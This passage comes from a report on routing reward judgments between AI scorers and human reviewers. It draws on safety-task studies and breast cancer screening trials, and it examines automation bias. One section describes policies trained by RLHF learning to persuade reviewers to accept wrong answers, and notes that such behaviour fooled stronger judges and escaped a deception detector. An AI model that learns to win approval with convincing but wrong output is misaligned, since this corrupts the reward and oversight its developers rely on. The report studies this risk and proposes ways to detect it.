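Routing by question type did no better. Shi and colleagues gave a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, a list of question types on which people had beaten AI in an earlier study, and asked it to route each item before anyone answered. The resulting answers scored on average about one point below GPT-5.4-mini's own, not a statistically significant difference. The patterns from the earlier study apparently did not carry over to safety tasks.

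### Why the two studies differ

The two projects share a lead researcher, Rishub Jain, and much of their method, so their different results probably come from the details.

Fact-checking suits deferral because the AI was right on 92% of the sentences it didn't defer, and raters could look up claims they doubted. Shi and colleagues chose difficult tasks, keeping only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. This leaves room for people to help, but also removes the easy cases on which a model's confidence is most trustworthy. Some of the answer keys are debatable too. In the task about preferred replies, for example, the user had seen earlier parts of the conversation that the raters had not.

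The confidence measures also differed in quality. In the fact-checking study, the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, so its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. That confidence was based on about 33 usable runs per sentence. Shi and colleagues used five runs, so agreement on a yes-or-no question could only be 60%, 80% or 100%. The models' stated confidence was not much more informative. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73% of the time and Gemini 68%. Agreement among the three raters did worse, at 64%.

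Pooling the tasks made this worse. Shi and colleagues fitted one threshold for each pairing of a model and a group of raters, using training items from six datasets together. But at 60% confidence, people did better than Sonnet on questions about cultures and Sonnet did better on puzzles, so no single threshold suits both. Rescaling confidence cut its average gap from accuracy to between 0.04 and 0.09 over the pooled items, but within a single dataset the gap stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. A developer who trains a policy on medical, legal and coding prompts would face the same problem, but could fit a threshold for each subject given enough labelled cases.

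The fact-checking study, by contrast, had an advantage because it chose its threshold on the same sentences it used to report its results. Its 1.6-point gain is therefore closer to the 0.9-point gain across the pooled safety tasks than it looks.

Search access mattered most for assistance. The fact-checker showed raters what it had found on the web. On factual questions, Shi and colleagues let the Sonnet they tested search, but not the Sonnet that advised the raters. Raters who saw the advising Sonnet's three suggestions were 26.3 points less accurate than those without help. It is unclear whether the raters themselves could search the web, because most instructions did not specify.

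Evidence without answers was the only form of assistance that helped the fact-checkers, and neither form tested in the safety tasks offered it. Shi and colleagues call evidence a promising next step. They also suggest asking raters for their own judgment before showing them any advice. A reward system could do both by giving reviewers the relevant documents and hiding the ensemble's scores until they have given their verdict.

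### Judging safety research

People may outperform models more clearly on questions with no answer to look up. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals.

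The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Two other leading models of the time, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

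Almost all the models in the test scored within two standard deviations of chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's 60% is only weak evidence of skill.

The researchers' 77% measures how well people agree with each other, not whether the preferred research would turn out better, because the correct answers were the researchers' own preferences. Baig and colleagues also kept only judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Before the discussions and this filtering, researchers agreed just 53% of the time. Deferred cases are likely to resemble the difficult pairs that the filter removed, and on those a single reviewer's verdict would be a poor guide to what other experts think.

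### When the policy learns to persuade the reviewer

All these studies asked people to judge a fixed set of outputs. In reinforcement learning, human verdicts shape the reward, so the policy can learn to produce whatever reviewers approve of, including wrong answers that look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The tasks were questions about long passages and programming problems, and people typically had a limit of three to ten minutes per judgment. Training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the passages and by 18.3 on the programs. The researchers had not trained the models to deceive, and a method that detects deliberately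 planted deception from a model's internal activity did not reliably detect this unintended kind.

An increase of that size could cancel the benefit of deferral. Suppose half of the deferred answers are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If the share of wrong answers accepted rises by 24 points, the reviewer's accuracy falls from 75% to 63%. That 12-point loss is larger than the 10.8-point lead that people had over the AI on the doubtful fact-checks. However, the automatic scorer might also accept more wrong answers, in which case people could still be more accurate than the scorer even though both got worse.

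Later work points to the same danger with other judges. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), policies trained with reasoning judges learned a style of answer that also deceived a larger model, so replacing the reviewer with a stronger model doesn't remove the problem. Having a model assist the reviewer may not help either. The assisted raters in the safety tasks repeated more of the model's mistakes, so an answer that fools the model is more likely to get past the person using it. Shi and colleagues warn that this kind of feedback could keep rewarding wrong or unsafe behaviour despite human review.

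A developer can watch for this by mixing recent rollouts with known answers into the review queue, such as programs that failed hidden tests. If reviewers accept a growing share of the wrong ones, the policy is probably learning to persuade them. More reviews of the same kind would make the problem worse, because each mistaken approval rewards the persuasive style. The same budget would be better spent on giving reviewers more time or evidence that the policy did not write.

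## What breast cancer screening shows about deferral in practice

Breast cancer screening shows how well deferral works when nothing is learning to exploit it, because tumours, unlike a model in training, don't adapt to the reviewer's judgments. The task otherwise resembles reward scoring. Programmes produce huge numbers of images, and the experts who read them are scarce and expensive. Only about six in 1,000 women screened have cancer, so the experts spend most of their time on normal images. A biopsy or a later exam often shows whether the first verdict was right, which helps researchers measure how well deferral works.

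In the German programme, two radiologists independently read four mammograms (breast X-rays) of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A reader's sensitivity is the share of cancers they flag, and their specificity is the share of healthy exams they clear.

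### How screening differs from reward scoring

The main difference between screening and reinforcement learning is that tumours don't adapt to the system that checks for them. If an AI system wrongly clears 3% of cancers this year, it will probably wrongly clear about 3% next year. In reinforcement learning, the error rate would grow as the policy learned to exploit the errors. Good screening results are therefore an upper limit on how well a developer can expect deferral to work during reinforcement learning.

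A threshold can become unsuitable when conditions change, even without an adversary. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service. The AI had done well on 115,973 archived exams, but the 9,266 live cases differed from these, so the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold.

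Automation is also easier in screening because few exams show cancer. A program that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.4% of the time, so an AI can safely clear many exams if it can recognise the most obviously healthy ones. A reward model that compares two responses lacks this advantage, because either response may be better.

Screening archives also include radiologists' readings of every exam, even the easy ones, so researchers can estimate how accurate radiologists are on the cases an AI would decide itself. Most reward data lack human judgments on such cases, so making the same estimate for reward scoring requires extra reviews.

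The record of outcomes is incomplete, though, because women whom both radiologists clear do not get a biopsy. If the radiologists missed a cancer, it is found only at a later screening or when it causes symptoms. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screening rounds an interval cancer, and the number of these is the best check on what a screening method misses.

### Two thresholds and a safety net

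Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested deferral on archived exams from eight German screening sites. Their AI gives each exam a score from 0 (no sign of cancer) to 1 (highly suspicious), and two thresholds divide the exams into three groups:

1. The AI classes exams below the lower threshold as normal.
2. Exams between the thresholds go to a radiologist, who does not see the AI's opinion.
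3. Exams above the upper threshold also go to a radiologist without the AI's opinion. If the radiologist calls one of them normal, a warning appears. Leibig and colleagues call this the safety net.

They set the thresholds on one part of the data. In the main configuration, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of healthy exams scored below the upper one. They then tested the system on 82,851 exams from two sites that had supplied no training data. The last two columns below apply their results to 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer:

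| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | 523 | about 6,600 |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 508 | about 8,600 |
| AI with deferral | 89.8% | 94.3% | 539 | about 5,700 |

The AI alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than a radiologist. With deferral, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's and specificity was 1.0 point higher (before rounding), while the AI correctly classed 63.0% of all exams as normal.

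A weaker reader can improve on a stronger one in this way because it decides only the cases it is good at. The AI scored a random exam with cancer higher than a random healthy exam 95.1% of the time across all exams, and 98.2% of the time on exams outside the two thresholds, where it beat the radiologists.

The two thresholds also affect different errors. About 3% of cancers, or 18 of the 600, fall below the lower threshold, and the system misses them even if a radiologist would have found them. The safety net recovers cancers that the radiologist overlooked, and it recovered more than the lower threshold lost, for a net gain of 16. False alarms fall because radiologists don't read the exams below the lower threshold and so can't wrongly flag them.

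The result held up fairly well at new sites, where the gain in sensitivity was about a third smaller than the 4.0 points at the six sites that had supplied the training data. Using the AI alone lowered sensitivity in several groups of women, but deferral did not significantly lower it in any group.

This was a simulation in which Leibig and colleagues combined the AI's scores with decisions radiologists had made years earlier, and assumed that a radiologist would accept every normal report and every warning. The data included only cancers that double reading had found, so the study can't show what the system would do with cancers that both readers missed. Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

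### Trading coverage for accuracy

Leibig and colleagues also tried other thresholds, which gives a real example of the risk-coverage curve. Here the upper threshold stays the same and only the lower one moves:

| Exams correctly classed as normal by the AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

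As the AI defers more exams to radiologists, they find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. Each extra cancer found also takes more reading. From the first row to the second, radiologists read about 1,200 more exams per extra cancer. This rises to about 1,800 for the next step and about 4,800 for the last.

A curve of the overall error rate alone would hide this tradeoff. Almost all the women are healthy, so false alarms far outnumber missed cancers. The overall error rate is about 4.8% in the first row and 6.7% in the last, so a developer who minimised it would choose the row that misses the most cancers. The same could happen in reward scoring if wrongly approving a dangerous answer is rare but much worse than wrongly rejecting a good one. A developer would then need to track the two errors separately.

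Leibig and colleagues also moved the upper threshold, keeping the lower one at its main setting, so that the safety net covered 5% of healthy exams instead of 1%. Sensitivity rose from 88.4% to 92.1%, and specificity fell from 95.0% to 92.1%. This added about 130 false alarms for each extra cancer detected, a ratio similar to that from lowering the other threshold, but radiologists had no additional exams to read before the consensus conference.

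A Norwegian analysis, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, found the same diminishing returns in 122,969 archived exams. An AI rated each exam from 1 to 10, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read those with low ratings. Per 100,000 exams, the results were:

| Exams left unread | Cancers found | Women recalled |
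|---|---|---|
| None | 610 | 3,200 |
| Ratings 1 to 5, about half of all exams | 600 | 2,600 |
| Ratings 1 to 9, about nine tenths | 530 | 1,200 |

Leaving the first half unread meant missing ten cancers, and leaving the next 40% unread meant missing another 70. A programme with very few radiologists might still accept the 70 additional missed cancers, so the curve alone can't determine the best threshold.

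A developer can also measure the AI's uncertainty directly instead of relying on extreme scores. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes how Verboom and colleagues did this in another retrospective study, using 41,469 Dutch exams. Their AI cleared or recalled a woman only if its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the remaining exams. According to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, the radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the exams, and the system found about as many cancers as ordinary double reading, with a similar number of recalls. Of the 332 cancers in the data, the system would have missed only one that was found at screening, which Healthcare in Europe shows.

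### Learning when to defer from past decisions

Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds by testing how the AI and the radiologists did together. CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, learns where to defer from similar records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, list the three things it needs for each past case:

- the AI's score, from 0 to 1
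- the clinician's verdict
- whether the patient had the disease, as shown by a biopsy or other follow-up

From these, CoDoC estimates how accurate the AI is compared with clinicians at each score, then applies Mozannar and Sontag's rule to an AI that someone else has already trained. CoDoC uses neither the images nor the AI's inner workings, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product.

On archived British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than common clinical workflows, without missing any cancers that those workflows found. In simulations that let the AI decide some cases alone, clinicians had to read only a third as many mammograms. Dvijotham and Cemgil stress that the work was theoretical and used only historical data.

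The same approach would work with a commercial LLM judge, because it needs only the judge's score, a reviewer's verdict and the correct answer. CoDoC typically needs just a few hundred examples, but they must include enough of the errors that matter. A random sample of 500 mammograms would contain about three cancers, too few to estimate the miss rate, so the sample would need extra cancer cases. A developer worried about a rare kind of bad rollout would likewise have to deliberately collect examples of it. Correct answers are harder to get for rollouts than for mammograms, because no test comparable to a biopsy can settle which of two essays is better.

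### AI support in the German programme

The PRAIM study tested the simulation's assumptions in everyday use of Vara's system. Its report, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The team included Vara staff.

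The 119 radiologists could open each exam either in Vara's software or in their usual program without AI. Vara's software marked some exams as normal in the list of cases, but radiologists still read every exam. It also showed a safety-net warning if a radiologist cleared an exam it had classified as highly suspicious. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's software.

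This freedom of choice created a problem the researchers had not planned for. Some radiologists used Vara's software for the exams marked normal and switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara's software at first lacked a useful zoom function. The AI group therefore had a larger share of easy exams, with 59.4% marked normal compared with 53.3% in the control group.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each exam by its estimated chance of having ended up in the other group. Suppose a pair of radiologists used the AI for 90 of 100 exams marked normal. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten a weight of 0.9, so both sides count as nine exams. The weights changed the results considerably:

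| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower, which could be due to chance. Without the weights, the increase in cancers found was less than half as large, and the recall rate was higher instead of lower, presumably because the radiologists who used the AI most also recalled more women.

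Two checks support the weights. A test with a made-up intervention correctly found almost no effect, and other ways of adjusting the data gave similar results. But the weights depend only on who read the exam and whether the AI had marked it as normal. If radiologists also switched programs because of something they saw in an image, some bias could remain. A trial that assigned exams at random would not need the weights.

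The safety net offers more direct evidence, because the software recorded what happened after each warning. In the AI group, it displayed a warning for 2,233 exams that a radiologist had called normal. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, most of the weighted gain of 1.0. (A second reader without the AI might have caught some of these anyway.)

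Radiologists rejected just over half of the warnings, whereas the earlier simulation had assumed they would accept them all. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were correct, but follow-up over two to three years should show how many of those women had cancer.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 0.6 more of these and 0.4 more invasive cancers, though the difference in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Some ductal carcinomas in situ would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. Whether a biopsy confirms a finding can therefore be a poor measure of whether the finding helps the patient.

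PRAIM also shows that radiologists found few cancers in exams the AI had marked as normal. Of 154,891 such exams in the AI group, they sent 8,032 to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with about one for every seven recalls in the group overall.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams the AI marked normal. Radiologists would have read 56.7% less. Compared with the control group, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected, and its recall rate would have been 15.0% lower. However, the calculation counts only cancers found during the study, so it leaves out any that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

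### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women, between April 2021 and December 2022, to either AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. It also followed them long enough to count interval cancers.

In the MASAI trial, AI software called Transpara gave each exam a risk score, which determined how many radiologists would read it. Exams with a low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and those with a high risk went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the readers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of exams went to a single reader. At least one radiologist read every exam, so the trial did not test whether an AI can safely clear women by itself.

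Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the results of the screening itself. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers in January 2026:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
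| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They recalled 83 more women, but the additional cancers account for 76 of these, so false positives hardly changed (772 compared with 765). Since every exam had at least one reader, readings could not have fallen by much more than half.

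Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show a reduction. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of an aggressive type, though the trial did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

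Sensitivity rose mostly because screening found more cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, which preserves about two thirds of the gain. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all. Earlier treatment may help some of these women, but two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many.

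The trial also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from the effect of the marks on the images. Most of the reduction in reading came from the risk scores, which removed the second reader from most exams. Removing a reader is unlikely by itself to increase the number of cancers found, so the marks may explain much of the increase in the trial. If so, a system that only decided how many readers each exam gets would save work without finding more cancers.

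MASAI is good evidence for varying human attention in reward scoring according to the estimated risk. A developer could assign one reviewer to most deferred rollouts and two to those where a wrong reward would do the most harm. MASAI is not evidence that the automatic scorer can safely judge rollouts without human review, because at least one radiologist read every scan in the trial.

### Leaving exams unread

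A later trial did test a system in which radiologists skip the exams that an AI rates as low-risk. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) applied both this strategy and standard reading by two radiologists to the same 31,301 women. Because every exam also had a standard reading, radiologists could still find a cancer in an exam that the AI had excluded. The standard reading served the same purpose as a random audit of uncontested rewards, except that it covered every case.

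With the AI strategy, radiologists read about a third of the exams and found 15% more cancers, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. But recalls also rose by nearly 15%. Skipping exams can only reduce recalls, so the increase must have come from the exams that the AI did not exclude. In the German and Norwegian simulations, by contrast, leaving exams unread reduced false alarms or recalls. Those simulations used decisions that radiologists had made without AI support, so they could not predict how radiologists would behave when most of the easy exams were removed and AI advice accompanied the rest.

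Verboom told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, in 2025 that some women might one day go home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram, but added, "We're not there yet." Larger trials could narrow the uncertainty about missed cancers. England began one in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That is more than six times as many as in MASAI. If the English trial counts interval cancers, it could show whether AI-supported screening reduces them or only finds more cancers.

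## How workload and visible AI advice affect reviewers

In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists could see the AI's marks or warnings while they read an exam. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a study of 150 exams, found that readers distinguished cancers from healthy exams better on average when they could see an AI's suspicion scores. But readers may accept the AI's mistakes even when the evidence they see contradicts them, a tendency called automation bias. Reviewers of contested rewards face the same risk if they can see the scores in dispute.

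### Wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

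| Readers | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still got most of these cases wrong.

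These figures don't apply directly to clinics. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the AI was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and real systems make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so part of the gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones.

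The high error rate is less of an objection for deferral, because a deferral system selects the cases where the automatic scorer is least reliable. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong on about 40% of the deferred sentences.

### Cancers that the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial AI tool instead of a simulated one. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 exams without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The tool marked areas it rated as suspicious. It missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 exams that had cancer. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed they also looked at slightly fewer points per second.

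The readers handled false alarms better. On 14 healthy exams that the tool wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these exams. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The AI showed three marks with scores of 10% or 35%, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

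Both changes mean that readers flagged fewer exams in the second round, so some of the lost sensitivity may come from a general reluctance to flag rather than from trust in the AI's verdict on each exam. All the readers worked without AI first, so the order could also have affected the results. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little previous experience with AI support.

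The result suggests a risk in having an LLM judge highlight the flaws in a rollout. Highlighting may help reviewers with the flaws the judge found, but they may search less carefully in the unmarked parts of the response, where human review can add the most.

### Good advice that reviewers ignore

People also reject correct advice. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, radiologists who settled disagreements overruled the AI on some women who had cancer. In about half of these cases, the AI had located the cancer correctly. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but doctors who could consult it scored 76%, about the same as doctors who could not, who scored 74%.

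It is unclear whether people trust an AI more than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first opinion when that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. But in an experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Hiding only the AI's scores may therefore not be enough, because two reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right if the second reviewer could see the first's verdict.

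### How much experience protects

Two other experiments found that experienced readers resisted wrong advice almost completely. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The residents then recommended what to do next:

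| Residents | Correct with a sound estimate | Correct with a misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The residents read text rather than images, so their task was closer to reviewing a rollout than most radiology experiments are. However, the misleading estimates differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, so an advanced resident could probably tell that something was wrong. Advanced residents' median confidence in the misleading estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among less experienced residents.

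*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI.

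Dratsch's very experienced readers did much worse than this, perhaps because adjacent BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart. If so, experience protects reviewers less on close calls than on errors they can recognise. Many of the reward judgments sent to reviewers are close calls, so hiring experts would not remove the problem.

### What happens to the labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the experiment closest to reward labelling. In it, 410 people produced over 7,000 labels for subjective tasks with more than one plausible answer. Some people saw a label suggested by a language model and others worked without one. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People followed the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly.

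Schroeder and colleagues then used the assisted labels to measure language models' accuracy. The models' scores rose significantly even though the models had not improved, because the labels had moved closer to the models' answers.

The same could happen when people review contested rewards. Suppose a judge is right on 60% of deferred cases, and independent reviewers would agree with it on 60%. If reviewers who see the judge's verdict agree with it on 80%, the judge appears to be 80% accurate. A developer might then defer fewer cases, and a reward model trained on the labels would learn the judge's mistakes as if people had confirmed them.

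### What reduces automation bias

The simplest protection against over-reliance on AI advice is to collect the reviewer's verdict before showing the advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. However, the advice can still mislead reviewers who are allowed to change their verdict afterwards. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students judged X-rays, then saw a heat map from an AI and finally its diagnosis. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, as it was on nine of the 21 exams. Every participant judged the X-rays before seeing the AI's opinion, so the study doesn't measure how much the initial judgment helped.

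A developer can avoid the problem by using the verdict the reviewer gives before seeing the scores as the label. If the reviewer changes their mind after seeing them, the system can store the second verdict separately. Comparing the two verdicts on cases with known answers would show whether seeing the scores makes reviewers more accurate.

Measures that leave the advice visible have a weaker record:

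- **Training.** In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. All the doctors had taken the course, so it may have reduced the effect without removing it.
- **Changing attitudes.** *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study, gave groups of radiologists different messages about AI beforehand and found no significant difference in their errors.
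- **Showing confidence.** Dratsch has suggested displaying how confident the AI is, but fact-checkers who saw a verdict together with its confidence still relied on it too much.

Long exposure to AI may also weaken people's unaided judgment. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In procedures without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in patients or season could explain part of the drop. Still, a developer who relies on reviewers' independent judgment has reason to keep testing them without AI.

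### How the queue changes a reviewer's standard

Even when reviewers see no advice, deferral affects them by changing which cases they see. Deferred cases usually contain more errors than the rest, and a reviewer who keeps finding errors may start to flag more readily.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied this with old mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read the exams without knowing that proportion, and read them again six weeks later with visible AI support:

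| Who read the exams | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| The study radiologists, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| The study radiologists, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| The AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Cancer is rarer in ordinary screening than it was in the study's exams. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed this and began to flag more exams. Other differences from ordinary screening may have contributed. The radiologists had no earlier images or medical histories to consult, and their false alarms didn't send anyone for further tests.

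The researchers had set up the AI for ordinary screening, and its advice moved the radiologists back towards that standard. They changed 168 readings from suspicious to normal and only six from normal to suspicious. Of the 168 changes, 111 were right and 57 were wrong. Almost all of the 168 involved exams that the radiologist had placed in the middle category of suspicion, which again suggests that advice has the most influence on borderline cases.

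Flagging more readily can be reasonable when half of the cases in a queue are bad, because a doubtful case is then more likely to be bad than it would be in a queue with few errors. It becomes a problem when the same people also audit a random sample of uncontested scores. Suppose 50 of 1,000 audited scores are wrong. Reviewers with the original radiologists' accuracy would flag about 50, which happens to match the true number. Reviewers with the study radiologists' unaided accuracy would flag about 354, and the developer would conclude that 35% of the scores are wrong when only 5% are.

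A developer can correct for this with cases whose answers are known. These reveal the reviewers' current sensitivity and their false-alarm rate, the share of good cases that they flag. Then

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.354 − 0.33) / (0.81 − 0.33), or 5%. But when false alarms are common, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the developer estimated the rate at 31% instead of 33%, the result would be 9%.

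The opposite shift is also possible. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. Reviewers who only audit uncontested scores may therefore overlook errors. Wolfe also points out that sorting exams by risk changes the proportion of cancers less than one might expect. If 0.4% of women have cancer and an AI removes half of the exams, the proportion among the rest rises only to 0.8%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found their shift at a prevalence of 50%, so it is a poor guide to ordinary screening, but a deferred set of rewards could come close to that proportion.

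Asking reviewers to compare two responses avoids most of the problem. If the system shows the responses in random order, the first is better about half the time, no matter how many errors the queue contains. Reviewers might still become more or less willing to call a tie.

### What a saved reading is worth

Deferral saves reviewers' time only if it doesn't create other work. MASAI reduced the number of readings by 44%, but reading exams is a small part of a breast radiologist's job. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated how Norway's breast radiologists spent their time on screening in 2024:

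| Task | Radiologist time per case | Total in person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Reading each exam twice | 2 minutes | 6.5 |
| Discussing suspicious exams (7.2% of the total) | 12.5 minutes | 2.9 |
| Examining recalled women (3.2%) | 60 minutes | 6.3 |

Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 person-years, only about 4.5% of the total work of the 70.7 radiologist positions in the country's breast centres.

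More recalls could easily cancel the saving. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, examining the additional women would take about 4.5 person-years, more than the AI saves. From the same figures, the break-even recall rate is about 4.9%. Hovda and colleagues note that trials so far have found at most a modest increase in recalls.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which replacing the second radiologist with AI led to 38% more cases that needed discussion to reach a joint decision. The same increase in Norway would mean discussing about 10% of exams. Hovda and colleagues estimate that the extra discussions would take 1.2 person-years, over a third of the saving.

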